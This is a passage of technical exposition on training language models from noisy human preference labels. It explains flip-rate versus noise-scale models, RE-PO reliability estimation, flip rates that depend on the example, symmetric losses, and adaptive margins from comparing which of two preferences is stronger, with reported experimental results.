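| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 79% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% | 80% |

At gaps of 1 and 2, the last two columns are almost the same, so only comparisons with an obvious winner can distinguish flips from noise. But the choice between the two matters in training. If a label favors a response that the language model scores 4 lower, the pull toward that response is 0.05 with a flip rate of 20%, compared with the earlier figure of 0.44 for a noise scale of 2. The pull is much weaker with flips because the label is probably a mistake under that assumption.

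### Estimating which labels are wrong

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the probability that each label is correct while training the language model. If the language model currently gives the recorded preference a probability of $p$, and the annotator's labels are correct with probability $\eta$, then the label is correct with probability

$$w=\frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta+(1-p)(1-\eta)}.$$

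For an annotator who is right 90% of the time, $w$ is 90% when $p$ is 50%, 50% when $p$ is 10%, and 16% when $p$ is 2%. Training alternates between using $w$ as a soft label and moving the annotator's estimated reliability $\eta$ toward the average $w$ of their labels.

Cao and colleagues added this procedure to four training methods, including DPO, and tried each with two language models. It improved the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The largest gain was for DPO on Mistral-7B, from 28.5% to 35.5%. That result depended on starting $\eta$ at 0.9, since starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave only 30.9% to 31.4%. A much simpler method, which uses the same fixed soft label for every comparison, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight cases.

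The data for those tests did not identify annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one person. They then estimated a separate reliability for each of the 227 annotators in MultiPref. Compared with plain DPO, this raised the win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. They did not compare it with a version that used one shared reliability, so the results don't show whether telling the annotators apart helped.

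They also prove that the estimated reliabilities approach the true ones if the language model already gives the correct probability for every preference. This assumes that the noise scale is right. Suppose nobody makes a slip, but the true noise scale is 2 and the model uses 1. At a gap of 4, the model predicts 98% agreement but the actual rate is 88%, so the method would wrongly estimate that about 10% of the labels are flipped. It can also underestimate the reliability of annotators with unusual taste, as can fitting a separate noise scale for each annotator.

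### Flip rates that depend on the example

Mistakes may be more common on some comparisons than on others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) predict a flip rate for each comparison from the lengths of the responses, their probabilities under the language model, and their rewards. Their flip model uses the average and absolute difference of each feature across the two responses, so the order of the responses doesn't matter. They alternate between training the flip model and training the language model.

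Using the reward difference as a feature risks counting small gaps twice, because the flip model could attribute ordinary disagreement about near-ties to mistakes.

Flip rates above one half cause another problem, because the model then learns the opposite of what annotators said. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ leaves the probability of every label unchanged. For example, labels that favor A 74% of the time could mean that 80% of people prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, or that 20% prefer A and 90% are flipped. The model can distinguish these explanations only by extrapolating from other comparisons.

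Xu and colleagues tested the method mostly on simulated flips. With 40% of the training labels flipped, a small model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-scored responses, ordered 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO and 54.1% for the best competing method. But the simulation made flips unusually predictable. It calculated a flip probability from features such as length and reversed the label whenever that probability exceeded 0.8, so a model with access to the lengths could largely infer which labels to reverse. Without added flips, the method still improved accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO.

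If the flip rate is the same for all comparisons, there is no need to estimate it. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which $\ell(\Delta)+\ell(-\Delta)$ is always the same constant $K$. The average loss with flipped labels is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta)+\varepsilon K.$$

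If all comparisons have the same flip rate, and it is below 50%, flips only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best model stays the same. If the flip rate $\varepsilon$ varies, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ gives less weight to comparisons that are more likely to be flipped. Nishimori and colleagues prove that minimizing such a loss can recover the order of the responses, but the method does not estimate how noisy each comparison is.

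### Asking which preference is stronger

Strength grades are hard to compare because annotators use the same words differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose showing an annotator two preferences, such as A over B and C over D, and asking which is stronger. The reward gap of the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

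$$-\log\Lambda\big(\Delta_{\text{strong}}-\Delta_{\text{weak}}\big).$$

Each update treats $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ as a constant, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also limit the size of the margin and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the model, because unbounded margins make training unstable.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback with labels derived from differences in the AI scores, and compared two ways of choosing the pairs of preferences. When every preference served equally often as the stronger one, the model's accuracy in ordering test pairs was about 8 percentage points higher than the best baseline's. It also outperformed a model that used the actual score differences as margins. The improvement came from weak preferences, and accuracy on strong ones fell.

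Pairing preferences at random made the model less accurate but better at estimating the size of the gaps, and it helped the quality of the generated answers. Random pairing gives strong preferences more influence because a preference stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one in about 90% of its pairings, while one stronger than only 10% is the stronger one in about 10%.

The two preferences can come from different prompts, so in principle these questions could help separate small gaps from large noise. In an earlier example, people preferred A to B as often as C to D, although the gap and the noise were both four times as large for A and B. Someone who correctly judged the preference for A over B to be stronger would add information that the choices don't contain. Chittepu and colleagues keep the noise scale constant, so they don't use the answers this way. Doing so would also require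 people to judge the size of a preference separately from how sure they feel. If A is better only because B contains a well-hidden mistake, a reader who misses the mistake may call the preference weak.
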